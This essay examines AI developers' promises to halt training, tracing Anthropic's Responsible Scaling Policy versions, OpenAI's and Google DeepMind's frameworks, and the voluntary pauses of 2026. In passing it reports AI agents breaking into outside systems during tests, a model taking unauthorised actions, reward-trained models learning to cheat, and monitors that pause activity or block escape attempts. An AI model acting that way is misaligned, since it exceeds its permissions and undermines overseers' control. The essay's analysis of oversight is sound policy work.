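**Can a legitimate body undo it?** Someone who wouldn't profit from the restart must be able to reverse a mistaken halt, under rules set beforehand. A promise that fails this test is hard to defend even if it passes the others, because any mistake would be permanent. Deleting a model's weights permanently after a single evaluation would fail this test.

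### A threshold that management says was too low

Suppose that in 2027 a developer's shareholders approve a charter clause that halts training if a model completes 60 of 100 secret tasks. A vote by four of five outside reviewers can lift the halt. The record of the decision includes a prediction that managers will find the threshold too strict once a profitable model reaches it.

In 2029 a model completes 66 tasks. Most of the managers are new, and they say they now know the threshold should have been 75. They cite a trial in which the model's help did not make non-experts any better at a harmless laboratory task. They add that rivals have sold similar models for a year and nothing terrible has happened.

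The managers' confidence adds little, because the people who wrote the clause expected them to be confident. The rivals' year without a disaster is also weak evidence, since most years would pass without one even if the yearly risk were 10%. The trial could be much better evidence, and the reviewers should take it seriously if independent researchers published their plan before the model took its test and reported every result. It deserves little weight if the managers ordered four trials after seeing the score and reported only the most favourable.

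The reviewers' opinion is stronger evidence than the managers' because the reviewers are less likely to call a correct threshold too low. Suppose there is again a 20% chance that the threshold is too low, and that the reviewers would call it too low 80% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it were not. If they call it too low, there is a 67% chance that they are right. If a second group, equally accurate and working independently, agrees, the chance rises to 94%.

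Training should stay halted while the reviewers examine the evidence. The managers knew about the clause when they took their jobs, and shareholders either voted for it or could read it before buying shares, so it is fair that they bear the burden of a short delay. The public did not agree to the clause but would suffer much of the harm from a mistaken restart. Based on the earlier calculation of when review helps, a short halt during the review seems worthwhile for almost any alarm that would justify a halt at all.

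If four reviewers agree with the managers, training can resume, and the board and shareholders can vote on a higher threshold for later models. If only three agree, the halt continues, even though the managers may be right. They can come back with better evidence, such as a second trial by a different laboratory.

The answer would be different if the clause fixed the threshold at 60 for ten years and let nobody review a halt. It would then fail the tests on new evidence and on correcting mistakes. The managers would have good reason to ask the board and shareholders to repeal the clause, and to publish their evidence before the vote, but they should not resume training until it is repealed.

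## Judging the halts AI developers have promised and carried out

No leading AI developer has announced a charter clause like the one in that example. Developers have instead published policies, which a company can rewrite by itself, and in 2026 two of them halted some of their work without a published rule that required it. Five questions help to show how much force such a halt has:

1. Is there a stated trigger, so that an outsider could tell whether it had fired?
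2. Who decides that it has fired?
3. Does the halt follow without a new decision?
4. Who can waive or change the promise?
5. What does the developer lose by breaking it?

Strength on one question can't make up for weakness on another. For example, a precise trigger is of little use if the managers it binds can rewrite it a week before the test.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse than the one below. The company said it would pause training if its models were about to need stronger protections than it had ready. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called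 this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

The trigger was fairly precise. Anthropic would test a model every three months, and whenever its effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to fire early, with a sixfold safety margin. If the danger began at 600 units of effective compute, for example, the test would fire at about 100. A model that narrowly passed at 99 units would face its next test by 396, still short of 600.

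If a test fired before the protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the model. What happened next depended on what it found:

- If the test had been too cautious, the company would write new tests and update the policy before it resumed training.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay halted until the company had defined that level and put its protections in place.
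- If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights at once and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

On paper, the halt began automatically, and only restarting required a new decision. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause and to keep its existing models available to partners during one.

The policy was weaker on the other questions. Anthropic's own staff ran the tests and judged whether a test had been too cautious. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not need the Trust's consent. The policy set no penalty for breaking the promise, so doing so would mainly have damaged Anthropic's reputation.

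In its clause on competitors, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

### How the promise loosened before 2026

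In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. Its staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough below each capability threshold, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument was good enough. The company said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Those are good reasons, but the change made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the trigger had fired.

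Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still included a pause. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, training would stop until that security was in place. If protections were late, though, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve interim measures they judged equally good. Anthropic expected that, with these measures, it would rarely need stronger restrictions.

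By then the clause on competitors was much broader. It applied if any other leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The clause let Anthropic escape its commitment with little penalty, and it was always fairly likely that a less careful rival would trigger it.

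The same version narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a stolen copy was less likely to lead to such wide use. Anthropic may have been right, but it made the change the same month it first activated the standard, for Claude Opus 4, so it was able to redefine a requirement just as it had to meet it.

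### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. The main reason Anthropic gave was that a developer that halts alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reported that, in a statement to *Business Insider*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

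In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave as a further reason that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. As with Claude Opus 4, quick tests of biological knowledge could neither rule out the danger nor confirm it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. More powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic added that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. RAND had described its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

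The change has defenders outside the company. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say their first reaction was rather negative but their view later became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option, and point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. They had already thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause.

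They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could mean a costly halt. This problem arises whenever the company that would have to halt also decides whether the threshold has been reached. But letting an outside laboratory decide would also have dealt with the problem while keeping the halt.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund, who share part of this concern, think that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, that rivals may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic let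 people believe the promise was more binding than it was. They add that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

The promise may have become unwise, and Anthropic may also have led people to rely on it, so both sides can be right. Anyone who applied the last two questions on the checklist in 2023 would have had reason to doubt the promise, since the board could remove it and would forfeit nothing by doing so. Anthropic has kept less demanding promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its more capable later models, which doesn't require giving up a lead, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6.

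### What replaced it

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development depend on its rivals. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

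Suppose Anthropic leads by six months, the next developer catches up by a month for every month Anthropic waits, and Anthropic considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. The longest halt its promise could require is then four months, even if the model is still dangerous after that.

The other promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their protections. The promise doesn't apply if even one competitor can't make that case. If each of four competitors has an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four do is 41%.

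Williams and Freund describe how this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong requirements that it could lower if others were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and will raise them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. It has moved from an unconditional halt with an escape clause to a conditional halt, which takes effect only if another developer acts first or Anthropic is well ahead.

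One procedure became stricter. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to go ahead, but if their case depends heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve it.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It also twice rewrote its threshold for automated AI research, which it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize". When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, the July terms did not require a halt, because the duty to delay also depends on what its rivals are doing.

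### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises a clearer halt. It describes two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. An internal group advises, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

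Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, allowed the company to pause development or deployment if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, but it also allowed other responses, such as more precise tests. The February 2025 version required the company's own governance bodies to judge the safety case adequate before general release. Google DeepMind added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

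| Question | Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a stated trigger? | Yes, tests at set intervals | Partly; it also depends on rivals | Partly; levels described in words | Partly; levels described in words |
| Who decides that it has fired? | Anthropic's staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leaders, whom the board can overrule | Google's governance bodies |
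| Does a halt follow without a new decision? | Yes, on paper | No | On paper, once leaders accept that a model is at the Critical level | No |
| Who can change the promise? | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust | OpenAI | Google |

Breaking any of these promises would mainly damage the company's reputation. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with that law. Even if the fine applied to a broken halt promise, it would be far too small to stop a developer that could gain billions by continuing.

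### The staff letter and the summer's pauses

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. They asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. AI Futures Project quotes their request for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

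The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The letter did not commit anyone to halt, so the signatories gave up little by signing, though doing so did make it harder for the companies to argue later that nobody should be able to slow them down.

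In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic, the model still believed it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

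Both companies traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A model trained this way can learn to cheat or do harm if that earns the reward. Pausing this kind of training was therefore a sensible response. But each company's managers decided after the incident whether to pause and when to resume. Some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the staff letter, which is possible, though the incidents alone could explain them.

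OpenAI then introduced something closer to an automatic halt. New monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the activity pauses automatically. Delay therefore leads to a pause, as it does with an expiring licence, and a false alarm causes little disruption because people can review it quickly. But staff who see many false alarms may start to close alerts without much thought, and OpenAI can switch the tools off. Anthropic built a similar system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, but the rest of the training can continue.

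In June 2026 a government order suspended two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic did not choose to stop, so the suspension is not evidence that the company would keep a promise to halt. It does show that a government can be the outside body that a developer can't simply overrule.

### The November measures

On 30 November Amodei announced several restrictions. The largest moved the start of pretraining from November to January at the earliest. Ortutay reports that no particular incident or security concern prompted the delay. Amodei wanted to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety".

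Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, gives the fullest account of the delay's terms. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and had already moved dozens. Smaller-scale research will continue during the delay, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

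Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause was to last until the company improved its misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. Models already on sale stayed available, including two released on 9 November.

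The last measure was the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for AI research, which Gangwar (2026) also describes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. This comes closest to a rule, since the wait starts with each new model, whether or not anyone has found a danger. But Anthropic adopted it as an experiment and can end it. Someone at the company also has to decide which models count as new frontier models.

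| Measure | What set it off | Who can end it | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in some training | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic's pause of several weeks in some training | Two incidents during tests | Anthropic | No |
| OpenAI's monitoring rule | An alert that staff don't resolve in 30 minutes | OpenAI | Yes, but only for short pauses |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A decision by its managers | Anthropic | No |
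| Anthropic's pause in general releases | A decision by its managers | Anthropic | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new frontier model | Anthropic | Partly; the wait starts by itself while the experiment lasts |

None of the large halts was automatic. Only OpenAI's monitoring rule clearly starts a pause without a new decision, and its trigger is a model's behaviour during training or testing rather than a capability threshold.

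### How much time the measures gain

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The postponement is much shorter than six weeks because research continues during the delay. When the training run starts in January, it can use any better methods the company has found in the meantime.

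The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress, because it applies to every new model. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for two milestones: an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to the first milestone | Delay to the second milestone |
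|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends for legislation | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. All the figures are uncertain, and they depend on a model of a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish.

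They also measure only time. The delay could be worth far more than two or three days if 100 more engineers make the weights much harder to steal by January, but it will have gained almost nothing if they achieve little. Anthropic could help outsiders judge this by reporting in January what the engineers had changed.

### What a voluntary halt can show

The halts of 2026 show that a frontier developer can stop part of its training for weeks and move staff to safety work. Lifland also sees the 14-day wait as useful practice. A company that has never halted might discover during an emergency that nobody knows which jobs to stop or who has to approve the restart.

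These halts are much weaker evidence that a developer would keep a binding promise. In Schelling's terms, a company that halts because it thinks halting is best is only carrying out a warning. A binding promise matters when the managers would rather continue, and the public record of these halts contains no sign that the managers wanted to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

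A short halt is weak evidence that a developer would keep a very costly promise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer would keep such a promise. Suppose also that 90% of developers that would keep it would choose a six-week delay, and so would 60% of the others, because it costs them little and pleases regulators. After seeing the delay, an observer should raise the 30% to only 39%. If the developer instead halted for a year at great cost, which 90% of the promise-keeping developers but perhaps 5% of the others would do, the chance would rise to 89%.

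Discretion has one clear advantage in this record. The summer's incidents involved models that acted without permission, which would not have set off a trigger based on a biology test. Managers who were free to respond could halt the kind of training that seemed to be at fault. An automatic halt should therefore limit a developer's power to continue but leave it free to halt for other reasons.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That promise takes effect only when the company's own beliefs change. Outsiders can't observe that change, and the company's commercial interests may delay it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the summer's pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

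Amodei's planned framework would partly achieve this. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before new models are used for AI research, and would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. He describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise. Under such a law, a government agency would decide whether a model could go ahead, and a company could not waive the decision. The law would still need penalties larger than a developer's gain from ignoring it.

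Anthropic could make its current delay more binding without waiting for Congress. It could publish the security and alignment standards it must meet before pretraining starts, and let its embedded evaluators decide in January whether it has met them.
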